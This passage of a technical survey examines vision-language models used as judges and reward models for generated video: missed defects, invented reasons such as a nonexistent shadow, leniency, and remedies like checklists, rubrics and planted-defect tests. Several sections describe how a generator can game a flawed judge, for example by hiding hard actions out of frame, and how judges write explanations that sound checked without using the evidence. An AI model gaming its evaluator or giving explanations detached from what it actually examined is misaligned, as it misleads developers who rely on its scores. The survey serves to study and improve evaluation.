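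Judges do notice severe damage. In an experiment with 30 videos, Diao and colleagues replaced the middle 30% of some videos with black frames, blurred it heavily, froze the picture or put a grey box over the center. The judge recognized the visual damage without any hint that the videos had been altered, but it missed sound that was up to 1.5 seconds late. However, black frames for almost a third of a video are far easier to spot than an extra finger.

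### Possible causes

The explanations for these misses are mostly untested, but some fit the results better than others.

VLMs may miss such defects because their training data rarely contains them. Most training photos and videos show hands with five fingers and solid objects that don't pass through each other, and the captions describe what is happening rather than any visual flaws. A model can do well on such data without learning to check a hand for extra fingers.

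The main evidence for this is that training on labeled defects helps, sometimes a lot. This evidence is indirect, because such training also teaches a model how to answer the question and how readily to flag a problem. A direct test would train two otherwise identical VLMs, one with defective footage and one without, and none of these studies does that.

Another explanation is that small defects get lost when the model turns a frame into tokens. Tang and colleagues suggest this for a clip in which a paddle passes through the hull of a boat. The error covers a tiny part of the frame, while the rest looks like a normal boat trip.

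The loss can be severe. The Verus-Insight model was trained on frames of at most 65,536 pixels, or about 341 × 192 for widescreen video. At that size, a finger that is 20 pixels wide and 60 long in a 1280 × 720 frame shrinks to about 5 × 16 pixels. Current Qwen models use one token per 32 × 32 pixels, and at that rate the finger covers about 8% of one token's area.

Compression is a less convincing explanation for large defects, such as a football that splits in two or a plank that rises by itself. None of these studies reports the obvious test, which is to enlarge the part of the frame with the missed defect and ask the judge again. If the judge then recognizes the defect, resolution was probably the problem.

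A third possibility is that a VLM's visual features capture what a scene means better than its exact details. Training a model to match pictures with captions does little to preserve details that captions leave out, such as the number of fingers on a hand. If a detail is missing from the features, reasoning about them in words can't recover it. Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Physion-Eval* that this may be why thinking hardly helped.

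Several comparisons fit this explanation:

- *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with human ratings of 1,146 videos. The correlation was 0.54 for clarity and 0.49 for causality, but only 0.37 for plausibility and 0.31 for continuity over time.
- *PhysicsLENS* (2026) measured how often a VLM scores a good video above a bad one, where guessing gives 0.50. The average for individual VLMs was 0.71 on whether the task was completed and 0.53 on whether the video was physically plausible.
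- The Gemini 3.7 Flash judge in *Ego2Act* was also more accurate on task completion than on physics.

These differences could also arise if people agree less with each other about plausibility than about whether a task was completed. But *PhysicsLENS* also found that simple software signals, one of which tracks vanishing objects, scored 0.70 at detecting physical violations without any VLM. VLMs alone averaged 0.58, and adding the signals raised this to 0.72. So the videos contained evidence of violations that the VLMs were not using.

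The last explanation is that judges lean towards calling videos realistic. Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALLELUAI*, report an extreme case from the travel company Expedia. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a short list of quality criteria and asked it to pass or fail 146 generated clips, with frames sampled at 2 fps. It passed every clip that human experts had approved, but the experts had approved only 28% of the clips it passed. These figures and its 30% accuracy imply that it passed about 142 of the 146 clips and rejected only about four of the roughly 106 bad ones.

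The Artifact-Bench results have a similar pattern. On the hardest level of the real-or-generated task, seven of the 19 models scored exactly 35.6%, or 36 out of 101. Their scores on the other two levels were also nearly identical, at about 48% and 62%. In total, each model got about 250 of the 500 clips right, as it would by giving every clip the same answer, presumably "not AI-generated". Tang and colleagues interpret the irregular scores across difficulty levels as a sign that models perceive difficulty differently from people. For these seven models, a simpler explanation is that each level has a different share of real clips.

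Besides being lenient, the VLMs ranked the videos poorly. They averaged 0.53 on plausibility by the *PhysicsLENS* measure, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a lenient judge can still get a perfect result. If leniency were the only problem, developers could solve it by making the judge stricter. For example, if a judge gave good clips an average of 4.8 and bad ones 4.5, a threshold of 4.65 would separate many of them.

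This bias also depends on the prompt, and asking a judge to describe defects can lead it to report false ones instead of missing real ones. When asked to describe defects in Verus-Bench clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an average of about three per clip across real and generated clips, and most of them matched nothing the annotators had marked.

However, more specific questions can improve judgments. In *PhysicsLENS*, asking about physics errors instead of general plausibility improved the ranking for eight of ten VLMs. In *Ego2Act*, Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores correlated at 0.32 with human scores when it answered a single prompt, and at 0.69 when it went through the steps one by one. The model was the same in both cases, so its visual features can't explain the difference, and some errors that look like poor vision are caused by vague questions.

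These causes probably work together. A judge with a strong tendency to answer "realistic" won't report a defect that its features encode only weakly, but it may do so if asked about the affected object.

### Training on labeled defects

The most reliable improvement so far comes from showing the model many examples of defects. To train REACT, Wang and colleagues had annotators draw boxes around distorted areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an explanation for each frame, with the correct labels and boxes in its prompt. About 6,000 examples remained after filtering. This suggests Gemini can often describe a distortion once someone points it out, although it may sometimes have based its explanation on the label alone.

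The table shows how training changed the underlying Qwen2.5-VL-7B on REACT-Frame.

| Training | Distorted frames flagged | Normal frames flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 2.1% | 6.8 |
| One pass through the examples | 39.9% | 15.8% | 24.1 |
| Two passes | 54.8% | 20.3% | 34.5 |
| Two passes, the second on labels and scores only | 66.4% | 34.1% | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 31.2% | 13.2% | 18.0 |

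After two passes through the examples, a model that had flagged almost nothing matched o3. Leaving the written explanations out of the second pass raised recall further but raised false alarms even more, so the model flagged more frames without getting better at telling defective frames from sound ones.

Wang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to the version trained on labels and scores, and recall reached 86.6%. The published figures imply that this final version was tested on a different mix of frames from the other judges, so they don't show how much of the increase came from better recognition. REACT's training data and the test also use the same definitions of distortion, which gives it an advantage over general-purpose models. DVAR's trained judge had the same kind of advantage over GPT-5.

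Verus-Insight is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 8,411 real and generated clips. Its developers turned each defect that annotators had marked into a neutral question, such as whether a hand keeps its shape, and paired it with the answer. To these roughly 12,000 questions they added about 24,000 whose answer was that nothing was wrong, because otherwise the model could learn to report a defect whenever it was asked a question.

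The model learns to write its own questions about a clip, answer them and then decide whether the clip is real. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a wrong decision earns no reward, while a correct one earns 0.2 points, plus up to 0.8 more for finding the marked defects in a generated clip or reporting none in a real one.

On Verus-Bench, this training raised precision from 5.2% to 17.1% but recall only from 14.0% to 15.0%, so the model made far fewer false reports but didn't find many more defects. The share of defective clips in which it found at least one defect rose from 34% to 46%. On a second collection, RewardData, recall rose from 18.1% to 37.4% and precision from 1.9% to 33.7%. But 2,000 of the training clips came from RewardData, so the gain there is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new material.

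Labeled defects look useful in these results, but they don't guarantee a large rise in recall. REACT improved much more, perhaps because it only had to check single frames for a fixed set of structural errors. Verus-Bench covers 18 kinds of defect, many of them subtle or brief, and requires the judge to describe each one specifically enough to match an annotator's description.

The training reward also affects how well a model finds defects. When the developers removed the written questions from the second stage of training, the model's accuracy at telling real clips from generated ones on Verus-Bench rose from 89.1% to 90.6%, but its score for finding defects, which combines precision and recall, fell from 16.0 to 13.8. A developer who compared the two versions only on real-or-generated accuracy would pick the one that is worse at finding defects.

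## Judges that report things the video does not contain

A judge that overlooks a sixth finger leaves a gap in its report. Judges also make false statements about videos, and these hallucinations come in three kinds:

- The judge reports an object or event that the prompt asks for but the video lacks. The prompt might be "a hand pours water into a glass" and the clip might show a hand holding a tilted jug with nothing coming out, yet the judge writes that water flows into the glass.
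- The judge reports a normal event where the video shows an abnormal one. The water level in the glass drops as the hand pours, and the judge writes that the glass fills up.
- The judge invents a reason for its score, such as a flickering shadow in a clip with steady light.

The first kind raises the score for text alignment, and the second raises the one for physical plausibility. Both reward the generator for a failure, often on the hardest part of the prompt. An invented defect lowers the reward and an invented merit raises it, though the score can also be about right when the reason is wrong. If the judge tends to invent defects in videos with hard shadows or fast movement, the generator learns to avoid shadows or movement.

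### How expectations replace evidence

Training on text and ordinary footage biases a VLM toward some answers before it processes any frames, such as that a tilted jug pours or that a rock lands before a feather. Clear frames can correct this bias when it is wrong, but if the relevant detail is small, blurred or missing from the sampled frames, the answer may reflect the bias instead of the video.

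Giving the judge the prompt can also bias it toward reporting the event the prompt describes. Suppose that without the prompt, the judge would start with a 50% chance that water is coming out of the jug, and that the blurry frames are three times as likely if no water is coming out. By Bayes' rule, the frames lower the chance of water to 25%. If the prompt raises the starting chance to 90%, the same frames lower it only to 75%, and the judge reports water. VLMs don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but their answers can shift in the same way.

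A strong expectation can outweigh fairly clear footage. If a judge's prior probability that the rock lands first is 99%, and the frames are 20 times as likely if the feather lands first, the probability for the rock falls only to 83%.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, looked for where Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses the evidence in a video. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's internal states at six stages of processing. For some questions, the classifiers did little better than chance at every stage, so the model had apparently never encoded the answer. For others, the classifiers could read the answer from the output of the vision encoder, which processes the frames, but their accuracy fell to chance by the last layers of the language model. In those cases, the model's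 priors overrode evidence it had encoded, so better questions might help.

The researchers also tested 12 VLMs with false claims from a supposed video expert, such as that someone was mincing food when the video showed slicing. All but one did worse than chance at rejecting the claims. With prompts this assertive, the models' answers hardly changed when the researchers replaced the video with random noise. A text-to-video prompt probably influences a judge less than these claims did, because it is a request and doesn't claim anything about what the video shows.

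### Blank, missing and swapped videos

Vision-language models can describe an image they were never given, using text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without supplying them. On average, the models described the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included the extra instructions that evaluations commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

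Four of these models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks, two of them about video, when they received no images or video. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would keep 31% of that accuracy by guessing at random. But when the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so it did better when it answered as though it had the image.

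Judges can ignore images too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs that choose the better of two text answers to a question about a still image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%. The judges tended to pick the more informative answer, and their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was the wrong one. The same models often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, so they could often tell what the image showed but didn't use that information when they compared the answers.

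These results carry over only partly to video judges. In Zou and colleagues' test, the wording of the two answers often revealed which one people preferred. A judge comparing two clips made from the same prompt has no such clue, so without the videos its accuracy would have to fall to about 50%. If its accuracy with the videos is much higher, it must be using the frames. The danger of a judge ignoring the video is greater when it scores one clip for text alignment, because it can write a convincing description of a match just by rephrasing the prompt.

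Another test swaps the video for one with a different outcome. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with image sequences from a simple grid world, where an agent must open doors or avoid hazards. It pairs each successful run with a failed one in which the agent attempts the same actions, but a small change in the world makes it fail. A reliable judge should accept the successful run and reject the failed one.

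Given the frames as separate images, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 67% of the successful runs and rejected the matching failure every time. Qwen3-235B also accepted 67% but never rejected the matching failure. GPT-5.4 accepted only 6%. A test using only successful runs would score the first two equally. Judging by the percentages, each judge saw only about 18 pairs, and grid worlds look nothing like generated video, so the test is better evidence that this failure exists than of how common it is.

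### Generated videos that break common sense

*VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested what VLMs report when a generated video contradicts everyday experience. Five experts wrote 141 prompts likely to produce impossible events and ran each through seven generators, including Sora, Veo 2 and Kling. They then wrote 3,233 questions, with correct answers, about the 987 resulting videos. They kept 800 questions for training and tested 20 models on the other 2,433.

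The *VideoHallu* questions are meant to be easy for people, but the highest score was 51.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, overall and on three of the 13 question types.

| Model | Recognizing things | Changes over time | Physics of motion | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.8 | 40.7 | 51.1 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.5 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
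| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 40.9 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0 | 42.9 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 37.3 | 46.7 | 45.5 |

In one Sora video, a bullet hits a watermelon, which explodes and then becomes whole again. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all failed to point out that this is impossible. Qwen2.5-VL explained the intact watermelon by suggesting that the bullet had missed or that the gun was a toy. It hallucinated in two ways, by assuming a normal event and then inventing a reason for it.

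An early version of the paper has a more telling example because it also tests the models without the video. In a Veo 2 clip of a falling feather and rock, the rock visibly does not land first. Li and colleagues asked the same three models which landed first, and all three answered that the rock did. The models gave the same answer when asked without the video.

The overall scores don't show how often judges hallucinate on ordinary clips. The experts looked for moments where models' answers differed from what people perceive, and a wrong answer can be a miscount rather than a hallucination. The comparison also has no human score.

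Step-by-step reasoning had small, mixed effects, although Li and colleagues conclude that short answers work better. With reasoning, Video-R1 fell from 50.8% to 48.3%, another version of it stayed at 50.6%, and VideoChat-R1 rose from 44.2% to 45.3%. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 800 reserved questions raised its score from 51.0% to 53.4%, and training it on real physics videos beforehand raised the score to 54.2%.

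Newer models do better on related tests, though the scores aren't comparable with those on *VideoHallu*. In *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.77 out of 1 across real and generated videos, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller Qwen3-VL models did better on the generated videos than on the real ones, so generated video isn't always harder. *No Place to Hide* (2026) also found that recent frontier models have moved much closer to human performance.

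Small open models, which developers often use as reward models, do worse. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes EventHallusion, a benchmark of 397 videos, some showing rare events and others paired with questions about events that never happen. *VADER* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65% on this benchmark, and 71% with a method that counteracts the model's biases without further training.

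### The invented shadow

The melting-ice clip from *Physion-Eval* shows how a judge can reach a correct verdict but invent the reason for it. Two people with science or engineering degrees examined each clip separately and marked the time of every error to a tenth of a second. A senior annotator then settled any differences. In this clip, they found that the ice sprays water with nothing to cause it, and that it later grows while it melts, which violates conservation of mass.

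Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported an error in the clip, but it gave the wrong time and attributed the error to a defective shadow that isn't in the video. Zhang and colleagues write, without giving a rate, that VLM critics often place errors at the wrong time and cite causes that don't exist.

If the judge's only output were "unrealistic", this would count as a correct answer, and the generator would rightly get a low reward. But if something about the lighting caused the verdict, the judge may accept the same growing ice under different lighting and reject a flawless clip with similar lighting. Someone who used the explanation to fix the generator would work on its shadows instead of the growing ice.

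Judges often seem to invent defects when they have to list what is wrong with a video. In *Verus-Insight*, many of the defects that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported did not match any that the annotators had marked. Some of these may be real defects that the annotators overlooked, but probably not most of them.

### Hiding the prompt and forbidding guesses

The easiest remedy is a stricter instruction. The judge in *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of generated laboratory videos, must never infer an event from the task request, from what normally happens or from the final state. It answers "yes", "no" or "unjudgeable". Diao and colleagues require their judges to give a time range for every verdict and to answer "unknown" when the evidence is too weak. A judge that sees only sampled frames must not make claims about what happens between them.

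Such rules give a judge an alternative to guessing. But they depend on the judge to detect when it is guessing, and Zou and colleagues' judges preferred false answers even though their instructions listed accuracy as a criterion.

The developer also has to decide how "unknown" affects the reward. If the score leaves out unknown items, a generator can raise its score by hiding difficult actions behind an object or outside the frame. If unknown counts as a failure, the generator loses points for some correct actions that the judge couldn't make out.

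Withholding the prompt removes one source of expectations. *VibePrevisBench* (2026) does this for simple 3D scenes that AI agents build with code. The judge, Gemini 4, first describes the video without seeing the agent's brief. It then receives the brief and checks whether its description contains each part of the story. If the description never mentioned pouring, the judge can't easily report it afterwards. The first description can leave out small details that are in the video, so this method is better for checking main events than details like the color of a cup. Withholding the prompt also doesn't prevent the second kind of hallucination, because a judge can expect a rock to land first without any prompt.

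### Checklists before the score

*FIRM-Video* uses a checklist to score how coherent the world in a clip is, and hides the prompt from the two VLMs that examine the clip. The first VLM lists the people, objects and actions it finds. A language model turns the list into questions about possible errors, using the prompt only to allow for intended fantasy. The second VLM answers the questions, and the score depends on the share of checks that find no violation, with more weight on important objects and actions.

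To score text alignment, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. The VLM then answers them with brief evidence. For the pouring clip, "Does water flow into the glass?" might get a 5, "Is there a glass?" a 3 and "Is the table wooden?" a 2. A clip that shows the glass and the wooden table but no water flowing would score (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5, before conversion to a five-point rating.

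Here the judge sees the prompt, and hiding it would help little because the checklist questions describe the same events. The checklist makes the judge answer separately about the water, so a good overall impression can't make up for a problem there. But the question still suggests the event to the judge, and the blind description in *VibePrevisBench* protects better against that.

The whole procedure is slow, so Zhang and colleagues ran it once on their collection of clips and trained a smaller judge on the results. The table shows the average difference between each judge's scores and human scores on 250 test clips, all scored from 1 to 5.

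| Judge | Text alignment | World coherence | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on checklist results | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Full checklist procedure | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.16 |

The trained judge's error on world coherence fell by more than half. On text alignment, GPT-5 did slightly better without a checklist. Part of the gain on world coherence comes from average scores that are closer to the human average, rather than from better judgment of which clips are coherent. The trained judge's rank correlation with people was 0.53, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.54, even though its error was much smaller. The full procedure reached 0.63, which suggests that answering the checks improves judgment.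 Neither error nor rank correlation counts false statements, so these results are only indirect evidence of an effect on hallucination.

The trained judge writes its explanation and score for a new clip together, without running a checklist. In its training data, the procedure set the text-alignment and coherence scores first, and a language model then turned the answers into prose. The judge therefore learned to write explanations that sound as if it had checked the clip carefully, whether or not it had.

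### Rubrics fitted to human ratings

In *RewardVerse*, the model writes a rubric of scoring criteria based on the prompt and the quality being scored, without access to the video. This means it can't relax the criteria for a bad clip or adapt them to a defect it has hallucinated. It then scores the video on each criterion and takes a weighted average.

Training also penalizes the model when the gap between its scores for two clips differs from the gap between their human ratings. If people rate one clip 1.5 points above another and the model scores it only 0.3 points higher, the penalty is the difference of 1.2 divided by the scale's range of 4, or 0.3. A judge that assumes a defective clip shows a normal event will tend to score that clip close to one without defects, and this penalty discourages that.

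Tang and colleagues measured how a rubric affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores before this training. When the scores were averaged over the token probabilities, the rubric raised their standard deviation from 0.258 to 0.471. When the model wrote its scores as text, the standard deviation rose only from 0.203 to 0.275, and two thirds of the pairs still tied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores varied too much, and a rubric reduced their spread from 1.50 to 1.16, closer to that of the human ratings.

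These figures show that rubrics help the judge use the scale better, as intended, but not that they make it report fewer things that aren't in the video. A rubric could even encourage the first kind of hallucination, since a criterion such as "the water flows smoothly into the glass" presupposes that the video shows water.

Invented reasons could also get into the rubrics used early in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each rubric after being told which of two videos people preferred, and the developers accept the rubric if Gemini scores the preferred video higher when using it. A rubric based on an imagined difference could pass this test, because the test checks only the order of the scores. Fitting the scorer to human ratings afterwards limits the effect on the scores but doesn't check the reasons.

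### Named frames and outside measurements

*Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench* (Hu, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) introduces VideoScience-Judge, which scores videos of physics and chemistry experiments. A language model writes a checklist for each prompt, and the judge, GPT-5 pro, may deduct points only if it has concrete evidence, such as a frame that shows the violation. The judge also gets a table of results from separate programs that detect objects, follow them from frame to frame and measure their movement.

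Without the checklist or the programs, the judge's ranking of seven generators had a correlation of 0.89 with the experts' ranking. The checklist raised this to 0.96, and the programs did not raise it further. The improvement is tiny, since the judge put two of the 21 pairs of generators in the wrong order without the checklist and one with it.

The scores themselves changed much more. The table compares them with the experts' scores, converted to the same 0-to-1 scale using the weights that Hu and colleagues published.

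| Generator | Experts | Plain judge | With checklist | With checklist and programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Kling 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Ray2 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Average error, all seven | | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The plain judge scored the weakest generator, Ray2, far too high. The checklist removed most of the excess, and the programs removed most of the rest. Hu and colleagues particularly credit the object-tracking program, because it provides concrete evidence when something jumps or turns into something else. These results are the best evidence so far that outside measurements can correct a judge's bias toward reporting that everything went normally.

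These are averages over many clips, however, so false reports in opposite directions could cancel out. For some clips, the judge also had a description of the correct outcome or a real video of the experiment, which a reward model usually lacks. The programs can also make mistakes. A tracker may lose an object that passes behind another, and the judge may then report that the object vanished.

### What a cited frame proves

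A frame number in a verdict doesn't prove that the judge used the frame, though it makes the verdict look well supported. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from the output alone whether a model relied on the image. Training can even separate a judge's explanation from the evidence it used, as with the explanations in *FIRM-Video* and the VideoScore2 rationales that GPT-5-mini edited to match the scores.

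Citing a frame or timestamp makes a judge's claim easier to check, because a person can look at the frame and see whether, for example, a shadow is faulty. Even if the defect is there, the judge may have guessed when it occurs. A randomly chosen time in a five-second clip has a 40% chance of falling within a two-second defect, and a judge that associates contact between objects with defects can cite the moment of contact without detecting anything wrong.

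Software can't yet reliably check whether a judge's report matches the video. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, tested four methods for detecting hallucinations about video on 2,000 deliberately difficult examples, and the best was 34.63% accurate.

Editing the frames gives better evidence of whether a reported defect caused a deduction. If a judge deducts a point for a sixth finger in frame 50, a developer can repair the hand in every frame that shows the finger, then run the judge again with the same instructions. If the deduction stays, the finger probably didn't cause it. If the deduction disappears, the developer should make an equally large edit to an unrelated part of the same frames, because some judges change their verdicts after almost any edit.

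## How to test whether a judge can be trusted

Repairing a defect in a video and running the judge again tests only one verdict. Before using the judge as a reward model, a developer needs to know how often it is right across many videos and which kinds of error it misses.

### Agreement with human preference

The usual test compares a judge's verdicts with people's. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduced WorldRewardBench for this purpose in May 2026. It gave video generators a first frame and an instruction, such as to show what happens when someone quickly pulls away a tablecloth. Fifteen trained annotators rated about 1,400 of the resulting clips from 1 to 5 on whether the right thing happened (weighted 40%), consistency over time (30%) and looks (30%). Ranking the clips for each case by their weighted average gave about 6,000 pairs.

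A "preference" here is a difference between two clips' weighted averages, not a choice an annotator made between them. Differences below 0.1 count as ties, and other weights would reverse some close pairs.

The table shows how often four judges agreed with these preferences, in percent. In the first two columns, the judge saw both clips at once. In the third, it scored each clip separately.

| Judge | Both clips, without ties | Both clips, with ties | Separate scores, with ties |
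|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 74.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 73.1 | 67.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 63.0 | 54.4 | 55.8 |

The small Qwen model did as well as the large one. Gemini may have done poorly partly because it got one frame per second, while GPT-5.4 got eight frames per clip and the Qwen models about ten. Three of the four judges were about 10 points less accurate when they scored clips separately than when they compared them directly. Reward models usually score clips separately, so the third column is more relevant for training.

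Accuracy also depends heavily on how close the two clips in a pair are in human score. The judge was right 89.1% of the time when the scores differed by more than 1.5 points, but only 47.5% of the time when they differed by 0.5 or less. Clips that one generator makes from the same prompt will often be that close.

The judge also misranked the best generators. People ranked Seedance 2.0 first and the two Sora 2 entries (one for 8-second clips, one for 12-second clips) fifth and sixth, but the judge ranked the Sora entries first and second. Wu and colleagues blame this partly on frame sampling. The judge got eight frames from every clip, so the longer Sora clips showed more events in the same number of frames, and the judge often rated this as better reasoning.

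Across all 11 entries, the judge's ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the human ranking, because the judge easily separated the commercial generators from the weaker open ones. Among the six commercial entries alone, the published ranks give a correlation of −0.37.

A different method matched the human ranking better, with a correlation of 0.96. A VLM answered specific questions about each clip, and a language model checked the answers against the known correct ones. But this method needs a known correct outcome for every prompt, and the VLM also got more frames (4 fps).

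### What good agreement can hide

A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still be blind to one kind of defect. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and in 50 of them people reject one clip because a hand has six fingers. Three judges all get 741 of the other 950 pairs right (78%) and differ only on the 50:

| Judge | Right on the 50 finger pairs | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always notices the extra finger | 50 | 79.1% |
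| Never notices it and guesses | 25 | 76.6% |
| Never notices it and prefers the sharper clip, which always has the finger | 0 | 74.1% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so the overall score barely distinguishes the first two judges. Accuracy on the 50 finger pairs distinguishes them clearly, but calculating it requires labeling each pair with the defect that decided it. Preference benchmarks such as VideoGen-RewardBench don't include these labels.

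Breaking down a judge's score by category, even into broad categories, can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the overall score. The best judge on WorldRewardBench scored 74% overall and 76% to 78% on three of the four categories, but only 62% on the fourth, which includes reading data and keeping text intact.

Many systems are validated much less thoroughly. *Genflow Ad Studio* (Das, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes advertising clips, has VLMs criticize them and regenerates the ones that fail. Three experts rated 25 clips to validate the VLM judge that scored the results, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's scores. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.93. Correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient.

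Das and colleagues hid the critics' discussion from the judge to keep the evaluation independent. This prevents the judge from copying the critics' conclusions, but if they are similar VLMs, they probably have similar blind spots, and the judge may well miss a garbled logo that the critics missed.

### Planted defects

A developer can test whether a judge catches a particular defect by adding that defect to a video and seeing whether the judge reports it. Diao and colleagues did this in their October 2026 experiment with 30 videos from *VibeVideoBench*. They re-encoded each video cleanly and made ten damaged versions of it. Gemini 4 Argon judged every clean copy and five damaged versions of each video, for a total of 180 judgments, with 15 videos per defect.

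| Defect | Reports that named it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black frames, grey box, heavy blur or frozen picture for 30% of the video | 15 of 15 for each | −1.5 to −1.9 on the related quality |
| Picture mirrored left to right | 15 of 15 | Same range |
| Soundtrack from another video | 15 of 15 | Same range |
| First and second halves swapped | 15 of 15 | Same range |
| Sound missing for part of the video | 7 of 15 | −0.80 on audio |
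| Sound 0.5 seconds late | 0 of 15 | −0.11 on the average of five qualities |
| Sound 1.5 seconds late | 0 of 15 | −0.16 on the average of five qualities |

When the sound was late, the reports often praised the synchronization.

The judge also answers dozens of pass-or-fail checks for each video. It described the problem in its written report on every mirrored and every reordered video, but most of the checks that should have failed still passed. The share of these checks that failed was only 4.5 percentage points higher for mirrored videos than for the clean copies, and 14.9 points higher for reordered ones. The judge instead lowered its scores for visual quality and content logic. A reward based only on the checks would therefore omit most of the penalty for a defect that the judge had described in writing.

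The clean copies give a measure of the judge's noise, since they look the same as the original videos but scored 0.12 points higher on average. Diao and colleagues conclude that gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 points between single videos are within judge noise, but the noise may be even larger. Their 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.03 to 0.22, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.27 points in the differences for single videos. By that estimate, even a gap of 0.5 points between two videos could occasionally be noise. This fits the human comparisons, in which the average of three judging panels agreed with people on 86% of the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5.

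The detection rates are rough because each defect was tested on only 15 videos. A judge that catches a defect 80% of the time has about a 4% chance of catching it in all 15. The picture defects were also far more obvious than a sixth finger. The physical errors that Irawan and colleagues inserted into real recordings are closer to the errors generators make.

A better test for a reward model would add the same defect at several sizes and durations to find where the model stops detecting it. As with repaired frames, the clean copies would need a harmless edit of the same size for comparison. The test would still cover only defects that its designers thought of.

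### Changes in presentation

A judge should give the same verdict when only the presentation of a video changes, and a different one when the outcome changes. Zhang and colleagues call this state-conditional invariance in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, from November 2026. They paired successful grid-world runs with failed ones and showed each run both as a single composite image and as separate images. The table shows how often a judge accepted the successful runs, and how often it also rejected the matching failure.

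| Judge | Accepted, composite | Accepted, separate | Both right, composite | Both right, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both formats every time, but only because it rejected almost everything. Consistency is therefore little reason to trust a judge unless the judge is also accurate. Judges of generated video can fail in the same way. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to exclude InternVL3-8B from their study, *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, because it reported no errors in any clip.

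The evidence that layout matters is suggestive at best, because the test was small and the instructions and some other conditions also differed between formats. Across ten judges, the average difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also varied the frame order, visual style and wording, and none of these 180 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

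In a larger test with 432 pairs of runs, GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right 32% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 9% of the time. In another test, with 98 pairs, replacing the pictures with a description of the grid raised GPT-5.4's rate from 47% to 77%, so part of the problem is reading the pictures.

### Order effects and text answers about video

A judge that compares two items may favor the first or the second regardless of quality. The best measurements of this bias come from judges of written answers about real videos. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VURB, a benchmark of 2,100 pairs of long answers, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. Each judge compared every pair eight times, with the order swapped at random.

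One measure of position bias is the gap between how often a judge picks the first answer and how often it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% has a bias of 20 percentage points. The bias was 20 points for GPT-5.2, 32 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 37 for the pairwise version of UnifiedReward-3.0. A judge that scores each answer separately has no position bias.

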